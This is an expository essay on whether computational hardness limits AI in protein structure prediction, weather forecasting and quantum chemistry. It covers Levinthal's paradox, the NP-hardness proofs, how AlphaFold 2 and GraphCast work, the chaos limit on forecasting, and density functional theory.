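Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, calculated how much guidance a protein needs. They borrowed an illustration from Richard Dawkins, in which a monkey typing at random would need about 10⁴⁰ keystrokes to produce the 28 characters of Hamlet's line "Methinks it is like a weasel". If the correct letters stay in place once typed, a few thousand keystrokes are enough.

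In their model of a protein, each of N links is either correct or incorrect, and there are ν ways for it to be incorrect. An incorrect link costs an extra energy U. Correct links go wrong at a rate k₀, incorrect links become correct at a rate k₁, and each link changes independently of the others. The average time t until every link is correct for the first time is roughly

t ≈ (1 + K)ᴺ / (N k₀), where K = k₀/k₁ = ν e^(−U/kT)

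Here kT measures the energy of random thermal motion. With N = 100, ν = 2, k₁ = 10⁹ per second and no energy penalty for incorrect links, K is 2, the numerator is 3¹⁰⁰, and folding takes around 10²⁹ years. If each incorrect link instead raises the energy by 2kT, a modest amount for a molecule, K falls to 0.27 and the numerator to 1.27¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. Folding then takes about one second, even though the number of possible shapes is the same.

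The model is deliberately crude. It assumes that every link is biased towards its correct position without explaining why, so it can't help work out the correct positions. It does show that a protein can fold quickly even if it has a vast number of possible shapes. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, described how more detailed models had led researchers to a similar view. A general bias towards the final shape lets a protein reach it by many routes, so there is no need to assume one specific pathway.

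### What the hardness proofs established

Proteins fold quickly, but that does not give programmers a fast way to predict the result. By 1990 many researchers believed that no such method existed. Ngo and Marks (1991), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, pointed out that this belief rested on the size of the search space and on years of failure, neither of which proves it. In an appendix on "fallacious intractability arguments" they compared two problems about road networks. Both have exponentially many candidate routes, but finding a route that uses every road exactly once is easy, while finding a round trip that visits every town exactly once is NP-complete.

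They then supplied a proof. Chemists often approximate the energy of a molecule with a formula such as

U = Σ K(l − l₀)² + Σ K(θ − θ₀)² + Σ K(1 − cos[n(φ − φ₀)]) + ...

The three sums run over the lengths of the bonds (l), the angles between them (θ) and the twists around them (φ). A zero marks the preferred values, each K sets how strongly the molecule resists a change, and further terms cover forces between distant atoms. A twist with n = 3 has three equally good positions, which cause the combinatorial explosion.

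Ngo and Marks showed that minimising this energy is at least as hard as partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They designed a chain with a straight stretch for each number, its length set by that number, and a flexible joint between stretches. They fixed the chain's ends in positions that it can connect without strain only if the stretches pointing in one direction have the same total length as those pointing in another. For the numbers 1, 3 and 2 this is possible, because 1 + 2 = 3. A fast method for finding the lowest energy of any chain would therefore also solve partition quickly. A second proof replaced the fixed ends with forces between distant atoms.

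In the hardness proof, the size of a problem is the number of flexible joints in the chain. This is a weakness because a chain with few joints can still be enormously long if the numbers in the Partition problem it encodes are large. Partition is easy when the numbers are small, so the proof leaves open whether the difficulty grows exponentially with the chain's length.

*Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard problem* (Unger and Moult, 1993) used a simpler model in which each amino acid occupies one cell of a three-dimensional grid. The energy is a sum over pairs of amino acids, and each pair's contribution depends on their types and the distance between them. Unger and Moult started from the NP-complete problem of arranging items in a row so that strongly linked items are close together. They represented the items as amino acids, separated by neutral stretches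 long enough to let the items appear in any order. They chose an artificial force that kept the items in a row, because leaving the row would raise the energy too much.

In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton largely removed the objection that real proteins do not have such forces. Their proof used the hydrophobic-hydrophilic (HP) model, which has only two kinds of amino acid, those that avoid water and those that do not. The chain lies on a cubic grid, and the best shape has the most contacts between water-avoiding amino acids. Berger and Leighton proved that finding this shape is NP-complete, and concluded that folding in this model belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Their proof also concerned exact answers. A fast method that always achieves at least three-eighths of the greatest possible number of contacts was already known for the same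 model.

### What the authors thought the proofs implied

Ngo and Marks concluded that, unless P equals NP, an energy-minimising method can be efficient for proteins only if it exploits some property that the artificial chains in their proof lack. They suggested that this property might be compactness, since real proteins contain very little empty space. They also noted that their result concerned the worst case and that approximate methods might still do well.

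Unger and Moult thought it very unlikely that the real energy function was an easy special case. They also applied the result to nature, arguing that even if every atom in a protein acts as a separate processor, the speed-up is only polynomial, so a protein cannot be sure of finding its lowest-energy shape. But evolution could have selected proteins for which the search is easy. A mutation that makes the working shape more stable tends to survive, while selection does not preserve the stability of rival shapes, so over time the working shape should come to have the lowest energy.

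They advised that prediction programs should avoid general search and "in essence mimic the pathway mechanism used by proteins themselves". AlphaFold 2 later avoided general search but did not imitate the folding pathway.

### Prediction before AlphaFold

Researchers could simulate the folding pathway of very small proteins. The Nobel Committee for Chemistry describes a one-microsecond simulation from 1998 in which a 36-unit protein reached a nearly correct shape. By 2010 researchers had folded several small proteins correctly in simulations lasting milliseconds. A typical simulation recalculates the forces every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so one second of folding takes 10¹⁵ steps. This required so much computation that larger proteins seemed out of reach for the foreseeable future.

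John Moult, who co-wrote the 1993 proof, helped found the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994. In this contest, the standard test of prediction methods, teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. The main score, GDT, is the percentage of amino acids placed within a set distance of their measured positions, averaged over several distances from 1 to 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about two-thirds the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. For proteins unlike any with a known structure, the best average score was below 40 until 2016.

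The first large improvement came from evolutionary evidence. Suppose that a large amino acid at position 20 of a protein touches a small one at position 75. If a mutation makes the first smaller, it can leave a gap that a mutation enlarging the second can fill. Two positions that tend to change together across many species therefore probably touch. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers turned to this statistical evidence around 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy without a revolutionary advance such as quantum computing.

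Early methods also picked up false contacts. If position 20 touches 75, and 75 touches 110, then 20 and 110 may change together without touching each other. Better statistical methods separated direct from indirect links, and neural networks learned to recognize the patterns. The first version of AlphaFold won CASP in 2018 with a score of about 60 on the hardest proteins. *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains that it predicted the distances between amino acids, turned them into an energy-like function for each protein, and adjusted the chain to lower the value of that function.

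### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind redesigned the system for the 2020 contest, CASP14. AlphaFold 2 goes from sequence to structure in five steps:

1. It searches databases for related sequences, usually versions of the same protein from other species, and lines them up in a table. Each row is a sequence, and each column is a position in the chain. It can also use the measured structures of related proteins as templates.
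2. It creates a second table, the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target protein. Each entry is a list of numbers that the network uses to describe how the two are placed relative to each other.
3. A neural network called the Evoformer updates both tables many times. Positions that change together in the first table alter the entry for that pair in the second, which in turn affects how the network reads the first. The network also compares entries in threes, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C.
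4. The structure module turns the result into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid piece, moves and rotates the pieces into place, and adds the side chains.
5. The system feeds its output back in as a new input three times to refine the structure. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

The network learned to do this from about 170,000 known structures, almost the entire Protein Data Bank.

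*Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT score of 92.4 at CASP14. The Nobel Committee for Chemistry regards a score of about 90 as equal to experimental accuracy, since experiments have errors too. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano, 2025) gives AlphaFold 2's median error in backbone position as 0.96 ångströms, less than the length of a carbon bond, and the next best method's as 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer.

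### Why the arguments did not stop it

AlphaFold 2 mainly works by making a fixed number of passes through a network, and the amount of computation grows polynomially with the length of the chain. It never lists the chain's possible shapes, so Levinthal's count has no bearing on how long it takes. It also doesn't search for the lowest physical energy. An optional final step uses an energy formula to remove small clashes between atoms, but it makes only local adjustments and hardly changes the structure.

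The hardness proofs are still correct. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time program can find the lowest-energy shape of every possible chain, and AlphaFold 2 is not guaranteed to do so. It predicts structures well for the proteins that biologists study, most of which resemble its training data. This fits the exception Ngo and Marks allowed for, a method that exploits special properties of proteins, although the network learned those properties from examples without anyone having to identify them first.

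The argument that molecular simulation takes too much computation was also right. DeepMind's paper *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) lists "the computational intractability of molecular simulation" among the reasons the physical approach had struggled even with medium-sized proteins. It would have been a mistake to infer that no other approach could work.

### Was the success predictable?

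Few specialists expected accurate prediction of protein structure. In *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022), 24 researchers in the field recalled that "few thought it possible or saw it coming". Whether they should have expected it matters for judging similar arguments, such as Ramez Naam's argument that protein folding is a reason to doubt a rapid takeoff in AI.

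Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has argued that the success was predictable in principle. Proteins fold reliably, and evolution has repeatedly found sequences that fold into useful shapes, which it could not have done if the relation between sequence and shape were hopelessly irregular. With enough data and computing power, a machine should therefore be able to learn that relation.

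One critic replies that evolution is a poor guide to how hard a computation is, because it had billions of years and a vast number of organisms. Its success shows only that the sequences it kept can fold. These sequences are a tiny and very regular subset of all possible ones, with only a few thousand basic types of fold. On this view, AlphaFold learned to predict the structures of sequences in that subset, and the general folding problem remains as hard as before.

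The evidence supports the critic's claim that natural proteins are special. Levinthal asked whether a random chain of 150 amino acids would have a unique fold and answered "Probably not". Plotkin and Wolynes (2003) explain that this depends on how high the body's temperature is relative to the forces that hold a chain together. If it is high, only a small fraction of sequences have a stable shape. If it is low, every sequence has one, but a typical random chain may not reach it in a reasonable time. Simplified simulations also suggest that the ability to fold is a product of evolution, according to *AI and the problems of protein folding*.

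But this barely weakens Yudkowsky's forecast, because biologists mostly want to know the shapes of natural proteins. The critic also goes too far in claiming that a program specialised for natural proteins must fail on all others. A hardness proof shows only that some inputs are hard, and some proteins that evolution never produced are easy. In 2003 Baker's group designed Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had seen in nature and a sequence unlike any in the databases. When they made it, its measured structure matched the design.

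The weaker step in Yudkowsky's argument is from "nature does this quickly" to "a machine can learn it". A protein can fold in a second and still take 10¹⁵ steps to simulate. AlphaFold 2 could skip those steps because laboratories had measured 170,000 structures and sequenced the proteins of many species. Until the 1990s the Protein Data Bank held only a few hundred structures. Someone who made the same argument in 1990 would have been right that prediction was possible, but could not have used the argument to tell how much data it would take or when there would be enough.

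### What is still difficult

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how it folds. Chen and colleagues compare this to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why". They want a theory that derives the structure from physics and chemistry. The computation needed for simulation is still a serious obstacle to predicting the folding pathway, because the archives contain finished structures and very few records of proteins folding.

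AlphaFold can also give physically implausible answers. Balasco and colleagues tested it on a small protein for which earlier experiments had measured the effect of changing each amino acid. When they combined up to eight changes, each of which could destroy the protein's structure on its own, AlphaFold still predicted nearly the normal shape. It also predicts the separate chains of human haemoglobin in the shapes they have in the complete molecule, although those shapes depend on the other chains and on an iron-containing group that the program did not take into account. Balasco and colleagues suggest that this bias towards folded structures has contributed to AlphaFold's success, since users usually want to see the protein in its working form. The same bias makes the program a poor guide to whether a mutation will destroy a protein's structure.

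Some proteins do not have a single correct shape. Fold-switching proteins rearrange themselves in response to signals in the cell, and Chen and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 "stumbles" on them. It has also had limited success with proteins that regulate others by moving among several shapes, and with disordered proteins, which have no lasting structure until they bind to a partner. According to *AI and the problems of protein folding*, around 30% of human proteins are disordered and another 20% contain large disordered regions. The difficulty with all these proteins comes more from the program having learned to give one structure per sequence than from the number of possible shapes.

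Proteins with few known relatives are difficult for a different reason. AlphaFold 2 first builds a table of related sequences, and for these proteins the table has few entries. Meta's ESMFold, released in 2022, does not need such a table, because its network learned common patterns from a huge collection of sequences during training. It predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins, many from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory, and more than 225 million of these predictions were made with high confidence. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that a successor, ESMFold2, has greatly enlarged the set of predicted structures.

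General-purpose AI also relies heavily on stored data to predict protein structures. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked leading coding agents to predict structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without them. The agents were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

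Researchers have meanwhile applied specialised systems to harder targets. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. Progress has been slower on RNA, a chain molecule that also folds. Balasco and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI had not been as successful with RNA as with proteins. AI systems have far fewer RNA structures to learn from.

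Entrants in later rounds of CASP have more often built on AlphaFold 2 than replaced it. In 2022, all the most successful groups used it in at least part of their systems. The 17th round ended in Rome in November 2026, and a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and complexes of antibodies with their targets. According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang's (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, the team's method runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of the structures they produce. The team also ranked first at estimating the accuracy of predicted structures, a skill the coding agents lacked.

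## Can machines forecast the weather without solving its equations, and does chaos still set a limit?

Simulating protein folding took too much computation for all but the smallest proteins, but weather forecasters have relied on simulation since the 1950s. In numerical weather prediction, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of physics to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change from one moment to the next. Since 2022, learned weather models, which are neural networks trained on records of past weather, have overtaken this method on most standard measures without solving the equations.

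People often confuse two arguments about the limits of forecasting. The first is that better forecasts need a finer grid, and the computation required grows steeply as the grid gets finer. The second is that chaos makes small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless, however much computing power is available. Learned models have largely avoided the first problem but not the second, although one pair of researchers argues that the limit set by chaos is much further off than meteorologists have thought.

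### What a finer grid costs

Halving the distance between grid points quadruples their number, because there are twice as many in each horizontal direction. The time step must shrink too, because the calculation can become unstable if air or waves cross more than about one grid cell per step. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps, so the model does eight times as much work. If the number of vertical levels also doubles, it does 16 times as much.

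ICON, a physics-based model developed in Germany, follows this pattern. In Selz and Craig's experiments for *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), it used a time step of 144 seconds on an 80-kilometre grid and 4.5 seconds on a 2.5-kilometre grid, with the same vertical levels. Going from the first grid to the second takes five halvings, so by the rule above the work grows by a factor of 8⁵, or about 33,000. The finest version took too much computing to run for the 45 days that one of their tests required.

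The computation needed to simulate the weather grows with the third or fourth power of the resolution. This growth is polynomial and far milder than combinatorial explosion, but still steep enough to force compromises. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes the compromise in hurricane forecasting. A storm's path depends on winds over a very large area, while its strength seems to depend on fine detail near its core. A global grid fine enough for the core would need too much computation, so forecasters have used global models for the path and regional ones for the strength.

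### What experts expected of machine learning

The simplest way to forecast from data alone is to find a past day with similar weather and see what happened next. In 1969 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist and one of the founders of chaos theory, estimated that close matches would take impractically long to occur. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a later estimate that the method would need 10³⁰ years of data, whereas today's learned models train on about 40 years.

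The estimate was wrong about learned models because it assumed forecasting by matching whole weather maps, which runs into combinatorial explosion because every region has to match at once. A neural network can instead learn how a certain kind of weather develops over a few hours and apply what it learned in one region to another.

In 2021 Martin Schultz and colleagues reviewed whether deep learning could replace numerical weather prediction. They thought physics-based models might one day become obsolete, but only after several fundamental breakthroughs, and they gave no date. The following year Huawei's Pangu-Weather slightly outperformed the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

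### How GraphCast and GenCast work

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, also from 2022, makes a forecast in five steps:

1. It takes in the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours earlier. Each state gives temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at many heights, for about a million points spaced a quarter of a degree apart.
2. An encoder transfers this information to a coarser mesh of points spread evenly over the globe.
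3. The mesh points exchange information along short and long links, so that conditions in one place can affect the forecast for another.
4. A decoder converts the result back to the original grid, which gives the state six hours from now.
5. The program feeds this state back in as input. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast.

In training, a computer adjusted the network's 37 million parameters to reduce its average squared error:

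L = average over times and places of Σ sⱼ wⱼ aᵢ (x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

Here x̂ᵢⱼ is the predicted value of variable j at point i, and xᵢⱼ is the actual value. The weights account for the area around each point (a), the height (w) and how much the variable usually changes (s).

*GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model it introduced produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The model beat the best conventional single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of weather variable, height and lead time.

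Training on squared error makes uncertain forecasts blurry. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected error averages the two into a weak, blurred storm that matches neither outcome. GenCast, DeepMind's next model, avoids this by generating many separate forecasts. Given two weather states 12 hours apart, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages until it reaches a plausible state for 12 hours after the second, much as image generators produce a picture. Different noise gives a different forecast, and the resulting ensemble shows the range of likely outcomes. DeepMind reported in 2024 that GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 targets and took eight minutes to produce each 15-day forecast.

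### Learned models in daily use

Weather agencies now run such models routinely. ECMWF put its model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, followed in December 2025 with a global model based on GraphCast. On 4 December 2026 ECMWF announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead, as Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS*. Forecasts that far ahead usually give the chances of, for example, an unusually warm week rather than the weather on a given day.

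Google has released live predictions from its cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, since June 2025. The model needs one pass through a network for each six-hour step, which makes it eight times as fast as GenCast. Alet and colleagues, some of whom work at the US National Hurricane Center, report that the model beat ECMWF's ensemble on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time they tested. Its seven-day forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's forecasts made 30 hours closer to the event. Its five-day forecasts missed a cyclone's true position by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's.

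The wind speed results matter more to the argument about computation. WeatherNext Cyclones predicted storm strength better than NOAA's specialised regional model, although its input grid has points about 28 kilometres apart and cannot show a storm's core in detail. It had learned how large-scale weather relates to storm strength from a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. Solving the equations on a fine global grid takes as much computation as ever, but forecasters no longer need to do so to get a good estimate of a cyclone's strength.

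### What learned models still take from physics

GraphCast's one-minute run time leaves out a lot of earlier computation. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, that combines old observations with a physics-based model, which fills the large gaps where nobody took measurements. AlphaFold 2 similarly depended on decades of laboratory work, but much of the work behind ERA5 was itself simulation.

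Most learned models also need physics for each new forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast from its physics-based model. GraphCast, GenCast and WeatherNext Cyclones all start from an estimate of this kind.

This dependence may not last. In November 2026 ECMWF began moving a system that forecasts directly from observations to real-time use, and says the system can capture significant weather events without the physics-based starting state. Training data is also improving. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) describes a successor to ERA5 that will cover more than 75 years, with the first part due in late 2027.

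### How errors limit a forecast

A system is chaotic if nearly identical starting states lead to very different outcomes. Forecasters never know the state of the atmosphere exactly, so every forecast begins with an error. Suppose it has size ε₀ and doubles every T days. After t days it has grown to

ε(t) = ε₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, we can set ε(t) equal to Δ and solve for t. This gives the predictability horizon, the time after which small errors in the starting state make a forecast useless:

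t = T × log₂(Δ/ε₀)

Selz and Craig put the doubling time at about a day for errors as large as those in current forecasts. At that rate, a starting error of one-hundredth of Δ gives a horizon of log₂(100), or 6.6 days. Each tenfold reduction in the starting error adds 3.3 days, so the first extends the horizon to 10 days and the second to 13.3. Computing power doesn't appear in the formula, which is why some writers treat chaos as a limit even on superintelligence.

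Under this formula, a small enough starting error would allow a forecast of any length. In 1969, Lorenz found a reason to doubt this. Small features of the weather change faster than large ones, and errors in them grow faster too. In detailed simulations, a tiny disturbance can make the pattern of clouds unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread to larger features. Each further reduction in the starting error therefore extends the forecast by less, because the remaining error grows faster.

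A simplified calculation shows how this can make the horizon finite. Suppose that errors in features of one size take a certain time to spoil the forecast of features twice as large. In the type of turbulence Lorenz considered, this time is proportional to size to the power of 2/3, so each halving of size multiplies it by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If the last step, to the largest weather systems, takes 5 days, then the step before takes 3.15 days, the one before that 1.98, and so on. Even with infinitely many steps, the total is

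5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ...) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The 5 days is only an example, and the sum is finite whatever number we choose. Measuring ever smaller features more accurately could extend the forecast horizon toward this total but never past it.

Lorenz's model gave a limit of about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, note that Charney and colleagues had already reached that figure in 1966 by extrapolating from an early simulation in which errors doubled every five days. They add that Lorenz's model left out important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged. Simulations with fuller physics have given limits of around 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Selz and Craig found a limit of 12 to 13 days with the ICON model, using a stricter definition of a useless forecast.

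The finite limit matters little for today's forecasts. In the ICON experiments, the faster error growth began only when starting errors fell below about a tenth of their current size. Until errors are that small, better measurements should keep extending the forecast horizon roughly as the simple formula predicts.

### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" to mean the rapid growth of tiny errors, which is stronger than ordinary chaos. In 2023 they found no sign of it in Pangu-Weather. They later tested six learned models, running each from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In the most detailed run of ICON, a physics-based model, the wind energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, two of the learned models, the differences grew slowly from the beginning, as if better measurements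 could extend the forecast without limit.

GraphCast and several others did show faster growth at first, but the likely source was the limited numerical precision of graphics processors. The differences appeared as noise spread across the map, while in ICON they grew in areas of rain and thunderstorms. When Selz and Craig ran two of the models on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. From about the third day, errors in all the learned models doubled at a realistic rate, so these models do reproduce ordinary chaos.

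Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to coarse training data, which they argue also helps explain why the models forecast so well. They trained networks on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them accurately and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average influence of small features on large ones without tracking the small features, whose errors grow quickly.

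Pangu-Weather gave a similar result. The version with 24-hour steps kept useful skill for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps kept it for 2.0 days and showed much faster growth of tiny errors. This is weaker evidence than the result from the artificial system, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so the network's own mistakes have more chances to build up.

A learned model can therefore be accurate for a week or more and still be a poor guide to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, because the atmosphere may have a butterfly effect that the model lacks.

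### The claim of skill beyond 30 days

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit directly. They ran a forecast, compared it with what had actually happened, and calculated how small changes to the starting state x would alter the error L. They then adjusted the starting state in the direction that reduced the error,

x → x − η ∂L/∂x

where η sets the size of the adjustment, and repeated this many times. They began with two-day forecasts and gradually lengthened them. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, optimised over 32 days, the predicted large-scale pressure patterns kept a practically useful level of skill for 27.5 days and some skill for 33.

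Finding the adjusted starting state requires already knowing next month's weather, so this method can't be used to forecast it. Vonich and Hakim present their result as proof that such starting states exist. They argue that a model that leaves out the small scales followed the real atmosphere for a month, although on the usual view small-scale errors should ruin any forecast after about two weeks. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists have assumed.

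The main objection is that the adjustments may compensate for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. The benefit to Pangu-Weather peaked four days into the forecast, when the adjustments reduced its error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the difference could come from converting the data between the two models, but Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments partly correct for errors specific to GraphCast. An earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar benefits in both models, but the larger sample did not.

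The adjustments might also resemble adversarial examples, tiny changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong answer. Vonich and Hakim reply that their adjustments make the output more accurate and on average form a physically sensible pattern. The adjustments strengthen the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. This supports the view that some of them correct real errors in ERA5.

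Selz and Craig still consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, because no learned model they tested reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. The existence of a good starting state also doesn't prove that anyone can make the forecast. A perfect model given the exact state of the atmosphere would stay accurate indefinitely, even if the slightest measurement error ruined its forecast within two weeks. The GraphCast result is a reason to re-examine the two-week figure, but nobody has yet used it to make a better forecast in advance.

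### Records and unseen storms

Learned models are trained on past weather, so they might fail on anything more extreme than their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020 that broke the records in the training data. ECMWF's physics-based model did better at almost all lead times. The learned models underestimated record heat, and their error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the old record, as if their predictions had a soft cap near that record.

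Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. A model trained on squared error predicts an average of the possible outcomes, which is nearly always milder than the worst of them. The paper instead compares ensembles, using heat in 2022. Google's WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble at predicting three days ahead whether a record would be broken. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

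Both studies can be right, since they tested different kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues thought learned ensembles would probably have the same weakness, but any such weakness did not make them worse than the physics-based ensemble for heat in 2022. However, Wessel and colleagues studied only one variable in one year, and their result depended on the data they used as the truth. The learned ensembles' advantage disappeared at some lead times when measured against ERA5, while it held but shrank to 10% at three days when measured against 5,778 weather stations. A standard statistical correction also let ECMWF's ensemble capture about as many records as the learned ones, though its probabilities were still less accurate.

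Machine forecasts of tropical cyclones are similarly mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that Google's FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, FGN underestimated the storms' peak winds. Part of the problem may be the training data, since ERA5 also understates these winds. WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on cyclone records, predicts wind speed much better.

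A learned model can sometimes forecast an event that is unprecedented in one place because its training data includes similar events elsewhere. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the highest figure in the training data was 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The training data contained storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues found no evidence that the models had extrapolated the heavier rainfall from weaker storms near Dubai.

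In 2025, some of the same researchers had tested this more directly by training versions of a learned model called FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). When they removed these storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast category 5 storms there, but when they removed them everywhere, it could not. Learned models may therefore be least reliable for a storm stronger than any of its kind on record, while the equations in a physics-based model would still apply.

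## Has machine learning got round the cost of quantum mechanics in chemistry and materials discovery?

The amount of computation in a weather simulation grows as a fixed power of its resolution, but in an exact quantum calculation it grows exponentially with the number of particles. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". He said physicists should therefore develop approximate methods that did not need too much computation.

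Decades before machine learning could help, researchers found methods that reduce the computation quantum mechanics requires. Learned models have since made the most popular of these methods far faster, so researchers can now screen hundreds of millions of hypothetical crystals. But most of these models reproduce that method's errors, and laboratories have confirmed only a small number of the predicted new compounds.

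### The exponential wall

Describing n two-state particles takes 2ⁿ numbers, which physicists call amplitudes. Fifty particles have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which fill about 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes) at 16 bytes each. Each additional particle doubles the storage, so 60 particles need about 18,000 petabytes.

Electrons in a molecule are harder still, because each can be anywhere in three-dimensional space. Kohn (1999), in *Nobel Lecture*, made a rough estimate of the consequences. The wavefunction, which is the full quantum description of N electrons, depends on 3N coordinates. If describing it accurately takes p adjustable numbers per coordinate, the total is

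M = p³ᴺ, with p between 3 and 10

With p = 3, a computer that can adjust a billion numbers can handle only N = 6 electrons, and Kohn thought clever methods might raise this to about 20. For 100 electrons, M is 3³⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, which he rounded up to 10¹⁵⁰. He called this growth the "exponential wall" and foresaw no advance in computer science that would overcome it.

Like Shannon on chess, Kohn drew a narrow conclusion from his large number. He thought the wall would stop traditional methods of calculating the wavefunction. But chemists mostly want a molecule's energy or how its electrons are spread out, and these depend on far fewer variables. He also noted that a wavefunction can be hopelessly inaccurate as a whole and still give very accurate values for such quantities.

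### How density functional theory avoids the wavefunction

Kohn had shared the Nobel Prize for density functional theory (DFT), which he developed with Pierre Hohenberg and Lu Sham in the 1960s. It replaces the wavefunction with the electron density ρ, the average number of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. Hohenberg and Kohn showed that the lowest energy of any set of electrons is

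E₀ = min over ρ of { ∫ v(r) ρ(r) dr + F[ρ] }

Here v describes the pull of the atomic nuclei, which differs between molecules. F, the universal functional, accounts for the electrons' motion and mutual repulsion, and is the same for every molecule and material.

Nobody has a practical formula for F, so Kohn and Sham separated out the parts that are easy to calculate. The remainder, called the exchange-correlation functional, has to be approximated. A calculation then takes four steps:

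1. The program guesses the electron density.
2. It works out the average potential that each electron would feel, including the exchange-correlation part.
3. It solves the quantum equations for single electrons in that potential.
4. It adds up the resulting densities and returns to step 2, until the density stops changing.

Kohn estimated that the computing time for density functional theory grows between the square and the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies the time by four to eight. By 1999, programs using the theory could handle hundreds of atoms or more, while wavefunction methods could handle about ten.

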